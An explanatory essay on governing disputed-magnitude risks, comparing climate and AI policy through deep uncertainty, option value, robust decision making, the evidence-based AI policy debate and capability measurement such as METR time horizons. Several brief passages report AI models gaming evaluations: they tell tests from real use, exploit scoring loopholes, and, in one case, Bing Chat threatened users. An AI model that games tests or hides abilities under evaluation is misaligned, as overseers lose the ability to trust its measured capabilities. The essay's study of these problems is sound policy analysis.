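# Institutions for Governing Risks Whose Size Is Disputed Among Experts

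## What it means for experts to dispute the size of a risk

Governments sometimes have to regulate a hazard while qualified experts still disagree about how much harm it will do, how likely that harm is, or when it will come. Damage to the ozone layer posed this problem in the 1970s and 1980s, climate change has posed it for roughly half a century, and advanced artificial intelligence poses it now. For ozone and climate, governments built standing institutions: monitoring networks, panels that review the science every few years, and treaties with procedures for tightening them. Many writers on AI policy now ask whether similar institutions could work for AI. Waiting until the experts agree is also a policy, and a risky one. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) argues that too high a standard of evidence can lead regulators to systematically neglect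 some risks.

### Four things experts can disagree about

Experts who disagree about a risk may disagree about whether the harm can happen at all, how large it would be, how probable it is, or when it would come. All of these can be expressed as disagreements about the claim that there is a probability *p* that harm of at least size *h* occurs before year *T*. An expert who thinks the harm is impossible sets *p* at zero for every date. Others accept that it is possible but disagree about *h*, *p* or *T*. Here, "disputed magnitude" means disagreement over how much harm a hazard would cause or how probable that harm is, and "disputed timing" means disagreement over when it would come.

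AI researchers publicly trade estimates of "P(doom)", the chance that AI causes an existential catastrophe, usually without giving a date and with only a loose idea of what counts as doom. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) reports estimates from effectively zero (Yann LeCun) to 99% (Roman Yampolskiy). Two people who both answer 10% might be thinking of different periods, one of the next decade and the other of the next two centuries, and they would want different policies. Risks with the same expected death toll can also call for different responses. A one-in-ten chance of 1,000 deaths calls for emergency planning, while a certainty of 100 deaths calls for routine prevention.

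Some disputes that seem to be about the size of a risk are mostly about its timing. Brookings' *Are AI existential risks real and what should we do about them* advises policymakers to focus mostly on more urgent AI risks, but accepts that they must eventually address the existential ones if laboratories want to build generally intelligent systems. Someone who expects such systems within three years could accept nearly all of the essay's premises and still reject its advice.

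Official procedures can turn these distinctions into rules. The British government's National Security Risk Assessment leaves out emerging risks more than two years away and risks that officials judge less likely than once in 100,000 years (Mengesha, Collins and colleagues, *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness*, 2026). Officials therefore have to take a position on *p* and *T* before they can list a hazard.

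### A disputed number and a disputed model

Experts who share a model of how a hazard works can still disagree about the value of one quantity in it. They usually agree on what sort of evidence would change their minds, and the disagreement tends to narrow as evidence comes in. When they disagree about the model itself, about which causes matter and how they connect, the same observation may fit both accounts, so new evidence may not narrow the disagreement.

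The economist Frank Knight made an early distinction in *Risk, Uncertainty, and Profit* (1921), using "risk" for uncertainty that people can measure and "uncertainty" for the kind they cannot. An insurer with long records of house fires faces risk in Knight's sense, while the founder of the first company in a new industry faces uncertainty.

Three researchers at RAND, an American policy research institute, later gave the harder situation a fuller definition. For Lempert, Popper and Bankes (2003), in *Shaping the Next One Hundred Years*, deep uncertainty exists where analysts do not know, or the parties to a decision cannot agree on, one or more of the following:

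1. the conceptual model that relates the main driving forces to each other;
2. the probability distributions for the key quantities in that model;
3. how to value the possible outcomes.

The words "cannot agree" extend the idea beyond Knight's. Each expert may be confident and have a complete model with a full set of probabilities, but if the experts disagree, the government that has to listen to them all still faces deep uncertainty. *Deep Uncertainty*, by Walker, Lempert and Kwakkel, describes a level of uncertainty at which people can list several plausible futures but cannot rank them by likelihood, either because they lack knowledge or because they cannot agree.

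*The Limits to Growth*, a 1972 study for the Club of Rome, set off a dispute over the model itself. The study relied on a computer model of the world economy, World3, in which growth tends to outrun natural resources and end in collapse. The model's builders assumed exponential growth, fixed natural limits, late and distorted warnings of scarcity, and limits that degrade under overuse. Economists replied that the model left out prices, which rise when a resource runs short and lead people to use less of it or find a substitute. Other critics said that a modeller with the same assumptions in the late nineteenth century would have forecast catastrophe for the twentieth, because nobody in 1900 could foresee the Green Revolution in farming. Better surveys of copper or oil reserves would not have ended this argument. Nobody could check the model in the usual way either, by comparing many forecasts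 with outcomes, because its forecasts ran for a century. Lempert and colleagues treat the episode as typical of long-range simulation, because any finite model leaves something out and an opponent can always say that the omission is decisive.

Deep uncertainty undermines the standard method for making decisions under risk, in which an analyst lists the possible outcomes, gives each a probability and a value, and picks the action with the best average value. When experts dispute the probabilities, the analyst has no agreed figures to use, and Lempert and colleagues expect the parties to choose whatever probabilities favour the policy they already wanted. Even when everyone acts in good faith, planning around the most likely case can go wrong. Pandemic influenza headed Britain's risk register from 2008 to 2020, and the country's preparations did not allow for the spread of infection by people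 without symptoms, a defining feature of COVID-19.

### Warming and frontier AI

Climate scientists have long agreed that carbon dioxide and other greenhouse gases trap heat that would otherwise escape to space, and laboratory measurements of how these gases absorb infrared light show roughly how much. They disagreed for decades about how much warming would result. From the late 1970s into the 2010s, scientific reviews commonly put climate sensitivity, the eventual warming caused by a doubling of carbon dioxide in the air, somewhere around 1.5 to 4.5 °C. The range stayed wide partly because the oceans warm slowly, so decades pass before the full effect of an emission shows up in the temperature record. Even so, scientists who favored high or low values were estimating the same quantity, and they could say what observations would count against their estimates.

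Lempert and colleagues thought scientists might agree on a probability distribution for climate sensitivity that would convince any reasonable party. They saw no prospect of similar agreement on other factors that matter as much to climate policy, such as the chance that new technology will make emission cuts much cheaper. The dispute over climate sensitivity is therefore part of a larger policy problem that is deeply uncertain.

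In AI the argument centres on frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. These are very large neural networks, programs that consist mostly of numbers. Training adjusts the numbers until the program predicts text well, and further training makes it useful for tasks such as writing software. Engineers do not program in specific abilities, such as finding a security flaw or planning a laboratory procedure. Developers can forecast fairly well how accurately a larger model will predict text, but they have no theory for deriving from that forecast what the model will be able to do, so they test it with exam questions, programming jobs or simulated break-ins. *Radical Optionality*, an essay on AI law, notes that a system may have capabilities that even its creators do not know about at first. Tests can also understate what a model can do, because a pass shows that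 it has an ability, but a failure may only mean that the testers gave it poor instructions or the wrong tools.

Experts disagree about how AI could cause harm as well as how much. Mengesha and colleagues plan for four classes of severe threat: concentration of power, loss of human control, and AI-enabled biological and cyber attacks. Each has its own causal chain, so a person can find the biological threat convincing and loss of control far-fetched. Experts also disagree about timing, and their timelines differ by orders of magnitude. The AI dispute has no equivalent of climate sensitivity, a single unknown that would bring the two sides much closer together if its value were known.

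Differences in background may explain part of the disagreement. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* reports that the AI experts least familiar with the AI safety literature were also the least worried about catastrophe. This could mean that the arguments persuade people who read them, or equally that worried people are more likely to read them. A survey taken at one moment cannot distinguish between these explanations.

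### The parts of a regime for disputed risks

Governing disputed risks involves seven jobs. Few organisations do more than two or three, so a working regime usually combines several organisations.

| Job | What it contributes | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Measuring | Gives all sides the same readings | Records of temperature and of carbon dioxide in the air |
| Eliciting judgement | Draws comparable probabilities from experts by a fixed procedure (structured elicitation) | Interviews in which climate scientists give ranges for climate sensitivity |
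| Assessing | Reviews the whole evidence on a schedule, under a mandate (periodic assessment) | Reports of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) |
| Setting a limit | Turns a goal into an amount | The remaining carbon budget: the carbon dioxide the world can still emit while keeping warming below a chosen limit with a stated likelihood |
| Reporting on scenarios | Shows the consequences of several possible futures, usually without giving their probabilities | Stress tests, in which banks work out their losses under a prescribed bad scenario |
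| Revising | Lets the parties change the rules as evidence arrives | The Montreal Protocol of 1987 on substances that deplete the ozone layer |
| Triggering action | Ties a stated action to a stated threshold in advance | If-then commitments by AI developers |

These jobs need different amounts of agreement. A measuring network can run while its users disagree about nearly everything else, and a bank can work through a scenario that its managers think improbable. Setting a limit requires far more agreement. A carbon budget makes sense only to people who accept a particular link between tonnes emitted and degrees of warming, so a dispute over that link would leave the budget without a basis.

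Mengesha and colleagues argue that triggers only partly avoid the need for prediction. Parties can agree on what to do if something happens without agreeing on when it will, but they can still disagree about where a threshold lies or whether a model has crossed it. AI developers' published thresholds differ substantially, and outsiders have no reliable way to confirm that a model has crossed one.

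### Whether climate policy is a fair comparison

The law professors Jonathan Wiener of Duke University and Arden Rowell of the University of Illinois have twice compared AI policy with climate policy. Wiener and Rowell (2025), in *Artificial General Intelligence and Existential Risk*, draw lessons from climate policy for AI that could match people across most kinds of mental work. Rowell and Wiener (2026), in *Adaptive Regulation of Emerging Technologies, Risks and Reactions*, argue more generally that new technologies often start with little information about their effects, keep changing, carry a chance of extreme outcomes, and provoke reactions to regulation such as evasion or backlash. They recommend rules with built-in reviews as the default, and scenario planning for the extremes. Their argument does not depend on any particular similarity between AI and carbon dioxide. *Lessons from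 complexity theory for AI governance* (2025) reaches a similar recommendation from the feedback loops and cascading effects that AI systems increasingly show, and adds public health as a second model. Stilinovic, Bailo and Hutchinson (2025), in *AI is moving fast. Climate policy provides valuable lessons*, make the case for learning from climate policy to general readers.

The economist Martin Weitzman wrote in 2014 that the risks of climate change were uncertain and potentially catastrophic enough to justify strong policy even if the worst outcome was unlikely. Resources' *Four Lessons from Energy and Climate Policy for Governing Artificial Intelligence* applies this argument to AI, which it calls "climate change on steroids" because some experts think the danger is only years away, while the worst of climate change is decades or centuries away. The argument supports taking some action but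 gives little help in deciding how much, and it would apply to any hazard for which someone can describe a catastrophe that nobody can rule out.

Writers outside universities have drawn more practical lessons. *To Address AI Risks, Draw Lessons From Climate Change* appeared in the newsletter Second Thoughts in the months after the 2023 open letter calling for a six-month pause in AI development. It points out that in both cases many different harms come through one channel, either greenhouse gases in the air or the capabilities of AI systems. It also predicts that AI policy will become a patchwork, as climate policy did when carbon pricing proved hard to enact. A climate campaigner's essay, *Notes from the other existential risk*, focuses on campaigners' mistakes. They let the public come to see the 1.5 °C target as a cliff edge, which the science had never supported, and when 2024 became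 the first full year above it, they had to explain why all was not lost. The campaigner suspects that arguments over when human-level AI will arrive are heading the same way.

Both of these sympathetic essays also list places where the comparison between AI and climate change fails. The first difference Second Thoughts gives is that warming can be measured objectively, while AI capabilities and risks are much harder to measure. AI will probably also move faster. *Notes from the other existential risk* adds that nobody claimed fossil fuels would cure cancer, whereas the expected benefits of AI are large, which makes restraint harder to argue for. This is hard to reconcile with the claim in Second Thoughts that the cost of AI safety measures would be trivial compared with the trillions needed to rebuild the world's energy system. The claim may hold for money spent on safety work, but it leaves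 out the benefits that a slowdown would postpone.

Writers disagree even on whether AI or climate change involves more actors. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) lists a greater diversity of actors as one reason AI is harder to govern than the climate. *Notes from the other existential risk* compares billions of emitters with a handful of frontier laboratories and a dozen or two states, and concludes that AI might be easier to govern, at least for now. The answer depends on which activity a government wants to control. Few companies can train a frontier model, but many people can use one, and the number of capable developers is growing.

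The Montreal Protocol on ozone is the success that advocates cite most readily, but its history may weaken their case. *The AI Risk Spectrum* attributes the treaty's success to clear scientific consensus, identifiable substitutes for the harmful chemicals, and money and technology for developing countries. Governments could try to copy the financial arrangements for AI, but they lack consensus on the risk.

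The sharpest objections concern the IPCC. Around the time of Britain's 2023 AI safety summit, *We need an AI equivalent of the IPCC* proposed an international panel to review the state of AI, its risks and its likely timelines. The Competitive Enterprise Institute's *Creating An IPCC For AI Would Be A Historic Mistake* rejected the idea and called the IPCC's reports "supposedly authoritative". In a forum discussion of *The Intergovernmental Panel on Global Catastrophic Risks*, one commenter raised a milder doubt, expecting rivalry between states and hostility to global elites to weaken any appeal to an international community of experts. A reply noted that the United States publishes its own National Climate Assessment alongside the IPCC's reports, often with the same people working on both.

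## When to act before a dispute is settled

A government facing a disputed hazard can act now, or wait for better evidence and act later if the danger proves real. Economists began to study this choice in the 1970s, when they asked whether to build on wild land whose future value nobody knew.

### The value of keeping options open

Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, and Henry (1974), in *Investment decisions under uncertainty*, reached the same result. Henry's example was a ring road around Paris that would destroy public forest. A planner can postpone the road and still build it later, but cannot restore the forest once it is felled.

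Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, reduces the argument to one tract of land and two periods. The owner can develop the land immediately or preserve it for now, but development is irreversible. At the start of the second period, the owner learns what preserved land is worth. Suppose development yields 2 in the first period and 10 in the second, while preserved land yields nothing in the first and either 0 or 18 in the second, with equal probability. An analyst who replaces the uncertain value with its average of 9 will recommend developing at once, for a total of 12. An owner who waits gets 14 on average, by keeping the land for 18 if it proves valuable and developing it for 10 if it proves worthless.

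The analyst's method would have valued waiting at only 10, because it fixes the second-period choice before the news arrives. The 4 it leaves out is the option value, which Fisher describes as the value of information to someone who has kept the choice open. The option value is never negative, because the owner can always ignore the news. It also does not depend on a dislike of risk. Henry proved that planners who replace uncertain quantities with averages take irreversible steps too often, even if they care only about the average result.

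Option value exists only where people expect to learn something. OECD guidance lists the chance to gather new information as a condition for it, alongside uncertainty and irreversibility.

Both emissions and their prevention can be irreversible. Carbon dioxide stays in the air for a very long time, which seems to favour early cuts, but prevention can involve sunk costs (costs that cannot be recovered). Kolstad (1996), in *Fundamental irreversibilities in stock externalities*, weighs the two effects. A country may want to emit less today in case the damage proves permanent, or to invest less in pollution control in case the equipment proves unnecessary. In an earlier model of Kolstad's, faster learning called for lower emissions now if prevention involved no sunk costs, but could call for either lower or higher emissions if it did.

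Pindyck (1998), in *Irreversibilities and the Timing of Environmental Policy*, found that uncertainty favours delay. In Pindyck's model, a government chooses when to end emissions of a pollutant permanently, at a fixed cost. In one numerical case with no random changes in the stock of pollutant, the government should act at once, however small the stock. With moderate randomness, it should wait until the stock reaches 6.74 million tons, and with four times as much randomness, until it reaches 16.21 million. This result follows from the assumption, which Pindyck admits may be extreme, that adopting the policy commits society to its whole future cost, while a short delay commits it only to a little more pollution. The case for delay is weaker if a later government can relax the policy.

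Gollier, Jullien and Treich (2000) found that the prospect of better science justifies earlier prevention only if people's "prudence", roughly how strongly uncertainty about the future makes them save, is more than twice their aversion to risk. They call this condition restrictive but plausible. Option value therefore supports early action in some cases and delay in others. It favours whichever course is easier to reverse, which is a reason to prefer precautions that a government can later lift.

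### A worked example

A simple calculation shows which facts matter most. Suppose a harm of size *H* occurs with probability *p* without restraint, and restraint now costs *c* and prevents the harm entirely. If the government waits, monitoring reveals the danger in time with probability *q*, and the government can then prevent a fraction *f* of the harm.

Waiting leads to the full loss *H* if the danger is real and monitoring misses it. If monitoring catches it, the loss is (1 − *f*)*H*. Weighting these two losses by their chances gives an expected loss of *pH*(1 − *qf*). Leaving aside the later cost of restraint, the government should act now if

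*pH*(1 − *qf*) > *c*.

Let *H* be 100 and *f* be 0.9. The table compares the expected loss from waiting with two possible costs of acting now.

| *p* | *q* | Expected loss from waiting | If restraint costs 5 | If restraint costs 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1 | 2 | Wait | Act |
| 0.2 | 0.5 | 11 | Act | Act |
| 0.02 | 0.5 | 1.1 | Wait | Act |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 27.5 | Act | Act |

In the first two rows the hazard is the same and only the monitoring differs. A government that is sure to see the danger coming should wait rather than pay 5, and a government with an even chance of missing it should act. Acting becomes the better choice when *q* falls below about 0.83. Poor observability therefore favours earlier action, although people often cite it as a reason to wait until they know more. A low *f* has the same effect. If a warning came every time but left only 30% of the harm avoidable, the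 expected loss from waiting would be 14, compared with 5 for acting.

The last two rows describe two experts whose probabilities differ by a factor of 25. Both would support a measure that costs 1 and reject one that costs 30, but they disagree about one that costs 5. Their dispute matters only for measures that cost between 1.1 and 27.5. Even in that range, a government needs to know only whether *p* is high enough to justify the measure. For a measure that costs 5, that means above about 9%, so experts who say 20% and 50% can leave their difference unresolved.

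Including the later cost of restraint changes little here. If the government must also pay 5 whenever monitoring reveals the danger, the expected cost of waiting in the first row rises from 2 to 3. False alarms would raise the cost further. A more serious limitation is that experts may dispute *q*, *f* and *H* as well as *p*. Someone who trusts the monitoring will want to wait even at probabilities that others find alarming.

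### When rare catastrophes dominate the average

The example gives the harm a single size, but real hazards have a range of possible sizes, and the largest may account for most of the expected loss. Suppose a loss of 10 has a 10% chance, and each tenfold increase in size makes a loss 100 times less likely. The contributions to the expected loss are then 1, 0.1, 0.01 and so on, which add up to about 1.1. If each tenfold increase makes a loss only five times less likely, the contributions are 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on, and the total grows without limit. Statisticians call a distribution fat-tailed when the probability of extreme losses falls this slowly.

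Weitzman (2009), in *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change*, argued that ignorance about how the climate works produces a tail of this kind. The spread of a bell curve determines how quickly extreme values become improbable. Scientists who must estimate the spread from limited data have to average over the possible spreads, including wide ones, which makes extreme values more probable than if they knew the spread. In Weitzman's analysis, this effect persists even after people update their beliefs on new evidence. If people are also strongly averse to risk, so that each further loss of income hurts much more than the last, the expected loss can become infinite. Weitzman called this the "dismal theorem" and put the burden of proof on anyone who calculates the costs and benefits of climate policy in the ordinary way.

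William Nordhaus, an economist who built some of the best-known models of climate and the economy, replied that the theorem applies to special circumstances. He agrees that standard analysis breaks down where the expected value does not exist, but stresses that this requires both a fat tail and strong risk aversion. If there is a limit to how bad an outcome can be, the expected loss is finite and analysts can compare costs and benefits as usual. But the result may then depend heavily on where they set the limit, and past observations provide little evidence for where it should be.

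Nordhaus's reply refutes the idea that a fat tail by itself justifies unlimited spending. If two hazards both had infinite expected losses, the theory would justify spending the whole budget on either one and would give no way to divide it between them. Weitzman's point about what to study still holds. When climate scientists agree on a best estimate but disagree about the chance of 6 °C of warming, that chance may matter more to policy than the best estimate, and an institution that reports only best estimates will leave it out.

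### Precautions that carry risks

The precautionary principle addresses a similar worry without a calculation. In the 1992 Rio Declaration, governments agreed that a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against threats of serious or irreversible environmental damage. Stronger versions of the principle forbid an activity until its promoters show that it is safe.

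The American legal scholar Cass Sunstein objects that precautions carry risks too. Closing a nuclear power station removes the chance of an accident there, but if coal replaces the lost electricity, air pollution will kill people. A rule against running any serious risk would forbid both closing the station and keeping it open. In the worked example, *c* has to include such harms as well as money. For AI, it might include delayed medical discoveries. In *Two Conceptions of Irreversible Environmental Harm*, Sunstein (2008) also finds irreversibility poorly defined, although some statements of the principle rely on it. Every loss is irreversible in some sense because time runs in one direction.

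This objection is strong against versions that require proof of safety, because they in effect set *c* to zero. It is much weaker against the Rio wording, since a government cannot tell whether a measure is cost-effective without counting the harm the measure does. But the Rio wording also requires less, as it only rules out one excuse for delay and leaves governments to decide how much precaution to take.

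### Measures that hold up under every expert's model

Robust decision making, a method Lempert and colleagues helped develop at RAND, starts with candidate measures instead of a forecast. Analysts test each measure against many models and sets of assumptions, look for the conditions under which it fails, and revise it. They want a measure that performs acceptably in every future the parties take seriously, even if it is the best in none.

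In the worked example with two experts, suppose that a government can pay 1 for a monitoring system that raises *q* from 0.5 to 1.

| Measure | Expected cost if *p* = 0.02 | Expected cost if *p* = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Wait with the existing monitoring | 1.1 | 27.5 |
| Act now | 5 | 5 |
| Pay for better monitoring and wait | 1.2 | 6 |

Neither expert ranks better monitoring first, but by each one's estimate it costs at most 1 more than the option they prefer. The government can therefore adopt it without deciding who is right, provided the new system works well. If the system catches the danger only 80% of the time, the worried expert's estimate of the cost of monitoring rises from 6 to 15, and acting now becomes the safer compromise.

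Mengesha and colleagues apply the approach to AI emergencies. They contrast it with "predict-then-act" planning, in which officials rank threats by likelihood and impact and prepare for those at the top. For each class of threat, they collected scenarios covering every combination of three yes-or-no features, such as whether someone intended the harm. They asked which government capabilities would help in each scenario and compared several rules for choosing among those capabilities. Mobilising government institutions and acting jointly with other countries came near the top under almost every rule, so a government could start building these capabilities before it settled its attitude to risk.

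The exception was a rule that counted only capabilities able to stop a crisis. Mobilising institutions met that standard in 4% of scenarios, and containing models already in use met it in 32%. These figures mainly illustrate the method, because the team rated the capabilities itself and covered only 13 of 65.

Robust decision making can work without probabilities, but someone still has to choose which futures to consider, and leaving one out has much the same effect as giving it a probability of zero. Mengesha and colleagues report that in the United States, 12 of the 15 national scenarios used to develop a federal list of emergency capabilities involved terrorism. As a result, the list leaned towards terrorism.

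### The evidence dilemma

*International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), for which more than 30 countries and international organisations nominated advisers, starts from what it calls the "evidence dilemma". AI systems gain abilities quickly, but evidence about their risks emerges slowly and is hard to assess. Rules based on weak early evidence may entrench measures that do not work, while waiting for stronger evidence may leave people exposed to serious harm.

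Both *q* and *f* from the worked example may be low for AI. Bengio and colleagues report that testing models before release has become less reliable because models more often distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in the tests, so dangerous abilities could go unnoticed. Presenting the first report of its scientific panel on AI, the UN (2026) warned that conclusive evidence may arrive too late to use. That would make *f* small even if monitoring eventually worked.

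In 2025, several AI companies could not rule out, based on their own tests, that new models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons. They had not shown that the danger was real, but they still added safeguards when they released the models. These safeguards cost them far less than withholding the models would have.

### The argument over evidence-based AI policy

The dilemma arose in 2024 over SB 1047, a California bill on the safety of the most expensive AI models. Zoe Lofgren and other members of Congress wrote that there was little scientific evidence such models would cause mass casualties. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill and called for an approach based on "empirical evidence and science".

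That September, seventeen researchers argued in *A Path for Science- and Evidence-based AI Policy* (Bommasani, Arora et al., 2024) that evidence of a risk should meet a high standard before governments adopt "highly committal" policy, because laws written without a clear understanding of the risk could do more harm than good. They pointed out, for example, that American and European rules applied to models above a certain amount of training compute (the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model), although no solid evidence supported the chosen thresholds.

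They also want studies to measure marginal risk, the danger a model adds to what people can already do with tools such as internet search engines. If a model adds almost nothing, restricting it leaves the danger in place and loses the benefits. Pindyck's work on sunk costs supports this side, since companies reorganise around a law and legislators seldom revisit it quickly. So does the lack of past cases against which to check estimates of the risk from human-level AI, which Arvind Narayanan, one of the seventeen, had pointed out with Sayash Kapoor in their book *AI Snake Oil*. Without such cases, the *p* in any calculation may be little more than a guess.

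In the meantime, Bommasani and colleagues call for more transparency from developers, an early-warning system that combines laboratory tests with reports of real harm, and a blueprint that links possible developments to policy responses, much as an if-then commitment does.

Casper and colleagues object that the available evidence is biased. Companies choose what to disclose. When Microsoft's Bing Chat threatened some users in early 2023, the company fixed the problem but never published an account of the cause. Researchers more readily study effects they can measure in a laboratory than slow changes in society. A record without disasters can also mislead, as it did with the space shuttle Challenger, which launched successfully nine times before it was lost. Companies also have a reason not to look for dangers, because lawyers advise them that their engineers' written warnings may be used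 in court. Waiting longer would do little to correct these biases.

Casper and colleagues therefore divide regulation into two kinds. Substantive rules limit what developers may do with their systems, as a ban on an ingredient limits what a food company may sell. Process rules govern how developers work and what they must document, as food companies must print nutritional information on their packets. A lack of evidence can justify postponing substantive rules, but it is a reason to adopt process rules, because they produce the missing evidence. The paper lists fifteen suitable measures, including registration of frontier models, independent risk assessments, incident reports and protection for whistleblowers. By its count, the European Union had fully adopted nine of them by February 2025. The United States and Britain had each adopted one, a government institute for AI.

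The paper also draws a parallel with industries that called for more research to delay regulation over tobacco, acid rain, the ozone layer and climate change. Casper and colleagues note that five of the article's seventeen authors had ties to companies that AI rules might affect, and that the article did not disclose these ties. Readers should know about such ties, but the ties do not show that the argument is wrong. AI Frontiers' *Smokescreen* finds the comparison with tobacco informative but limited, since some leading figures in AI draw attention to AI's risks themselves.

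The two papers disagree less about what to do next than their tone suggests. Bommasani and colleagues reserve their high standard for measures that commit a government heavily, and most of the measures Casper and colleagues recommend do not. In a later Stanford HAI interview, *Top Scholars Call for Evidence-Based Approach to AI Policy*, Bommasani said that governments should speed up the production of evidence rather than let the lack of it stop them from acting. Process rules, like the better monitoring in the table above, are fairly cheap and likely to raise *q*.

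Casper and colleagues probably understate the burden of such rules. They call the burden of registering models practically negligible compared with all the risks that AI poses to society. They should compare it with only the part of those risks that registration would remove, which may be small. Critics also fear that process rules will lead to heavier ones. Casper and colleagues answer that this would happen only if the information persuaded policymakers, which is the proper role of evidence.

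Some bills combine rules about process with rules about substance. SB 1047's process rules would have required developers to write safety plans and hire outside auditors. A substantive rule would also have barred them from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. To comply with that rule, a developer would have had to judge how large a disputed risk was.

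## What can be measured in climate change and in AI development

How long a government can safely wait depends largely on *q*, the chance that monitoring reveals the danger in time. Climate scientists can measure almost every step from emissions to heatwaves, and they publish the results. In AI, the companies that a government might want to regulate hold most of the measurements, and there is no good way to measure some important quantities.

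### From emissions to damage

*Indicators of Global Climate Change 2025* (Forster, Walsh and colleagues, 2026) combines more than 40 global datasets in an update that appears every year between the IPCC's much longer reports. Researchers estimate emissions mainly from records of activity, such as the fuel a country burns. The world total for 2024 was 56.8 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent (a unit that converts other greenhouse gases into carbon dioxide), give or take 5.5 billion. The uncertainty is about 8% for carbon dioxide from fossil fuels and industry, but 70% for carbon dioxide from changes in land use. Governments' own inventories add up to 45.7 billion tonnes for 2023, compared with the scientists' 56.3 billion. Most of the gap is a difference in accounting, because governments subtract the carbon absorbed by extra forest growth that the scientists treat as natural.

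Concentrations are far easier to measure. In 2025 the air held 425.6 parts per million of carbon dioxide, with an error of 0.4. Researchers can also use concentrations to check the emissions that countries report. They can work backwards from the methane in the air to estimate how much a country released, even without its cooperation. On average, they find that national inventories are too low.

As greenhouse gases build up, the Earth absorbs more energy from the sun than it sends back to space. Ocean instruments and satellites track the difference, known as the energy imbalance, which has more than doubled since 1976–1995. It measures how fast heat is accumulating, even in years when the surface temperature barely rises.

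Between 2016 and 2025, the Earth's surface was on average 1.26 °C warmer than in 1850–1900, with an uncertainty range of 1.13 to 1.36 °C. Forster and colleagues attribute 1.24 °C of this warming to human activity. The range for that estimate is wider, at 1.0 to 1.5 °C, because nobody can observe the same decade without human emissions.

There are fewer measurements of the damage from warming than of warming itself. The indicators include days of marine heatwave, which more than tripled between 1991 and 2025, as well as extreme land temperatures, rainfall and sea level. Deaths and lost income also depend on where people live and how well they prepare, and Forster and colleagues leave health effects to a separate series of reports, the Lancet Countdown.

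This observing system depends on public money. Forster and colleagues warn that geopolitical and funding decisions threaten future monitoring, including the ocean and satellite measurements used to estimate Earth's energy imbalance. A government that cut funding and restored it five years later could buy new instruments, but it could not recover the measurements missed in those years.

### From chips to harm

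The corresponding chain for AI starts with the chips that companies install in data centres.

| Link | What someone could measure | Who sees it |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | Number and type in use | Chipmakers and data-centre owners; outsiders can estimate from sales, power supply and satellite pictures |
| Training compute | Arithmetic operations used in training | The developer; outsiders estimate it from clues such as the company's supply of chips |
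| Trained model | Pretraining loss, a measure of how badly the model predicts unseen text after its first training stage | The developer, or anyone if the developer publishes the model |
| Tested ability | Scores on exams, programming jobs and simulated attacks | The developer first; independent testers usually after release |
| Use | Records of what people ask for and what the model does | The company that runs the model; nobody has a full view of models that people run on their own machines |
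| Harm | Crimes, accidents, deaths, lost jobs | Victims, police, employers and others, who may not know that AI was involved |

Compute is the part of AI development that outsiders can observe most easily, because a large data centre is hard to hide. Wheatley (2026), in *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development*, quotes Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, as calling compute "among the most verifiable inputs" to AI research. Later stages are harder to observe. Laboratories rarely share data on pretraining loss, according to Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, and companies can use a model internally for months before outsiders can test it.

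AI also lacks an equivalent of the methane check. Other countries can detect a country's unreported methane by sampling the air, but a company's unreleased models leave no comparable trace of what they can do.

### Ability measured in human working time

METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models, has made the best-known attempt to put AI ability on a meaningful scale. It measures a model's "time horizon", the length of task, in human working time, that the model completes with a 50% success rate. The figure indicates how hard the tasks are, and when a model succeeds, it usually finishes several times faster than a person would.

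METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the procedure. METR pays professionals in software, machine learning and cybersecurity to attempt most of the tasks, and takes the geometric mean of the successful times as a task's length. The model then attempts each task six times. Reviewers look for runs in which it earned credit by exploiting a flaw in the scoring, and correct the results. METR then fits a logistic curve, an S-shaped curve that relates the chance of success to the length of the task. It has roughly the form

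*P* = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)ᵇ),

where *t* is the length of the task, *h* is the model's time horizon and *b* determines how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h*, the chance is one half. If *b* is 1, a model with a two-hour horizon has an 80% chance at a half-hour task and a 20% chance at an eight-hour one.

Tasks of the same length can differ greatly in difficulty. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

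METR measures a task's length by how long it takes professionals who get the same instructions as the model and know little about the project. Someone who already knew the project would usually be faster. The tasks also have clear goals that a computer can score, and METR has found that models do worse on messier work.

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* tracks the growth in the length of tasks that AI models can complete, measured by how long the tasks take people. In March 2024, Claude Opus 3 could complete software tasks of about four minutes. A year later, Claude Sonnet 3.7 could complete tasks of an hour and a half, and a year after that, Claude Opus 4.6 could complete tasks of 12 hours. The doubling time has fallen from about seven months to about four.

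In spring 2026 this growth took models to the limit of what METR's tasks could measure. METR estimated the horizon of Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours at least, with an interval of 8.5 to 55 hours. Testers need many tasks that a model fails to find the task length at which it fails half the time, and METR had few that were hard enough. When METR (2026) enlarged its collection to 228 tasks in January 2026, only 31 took eight hours or more. People had timed five of those, and METR estimated the length of the other 26.

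METR now warns that its measurements of time horizons above 16 hours are unreliable. A month before the warning, *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) suggested that METR's time-horizon chart might soon be obsolete. By August METR had added no newer models to the chart, leaving Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 and GPT-5.5, among others, without a figure. In November, METR's latest review of public models, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), reported that the abilities most relevant to AI research were also getting harder to measure.

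Longer tasks would raise the ceiling, but measuring how long they take people would require much more work. Three human attempts at each of 30 tasks that take 40 hours would add up to 3,600 hours of skilled work, or about two years of one person's time. At a doubling time of four months, a 40-hour ceiling would last only about five months longer than the old 16-hour one.

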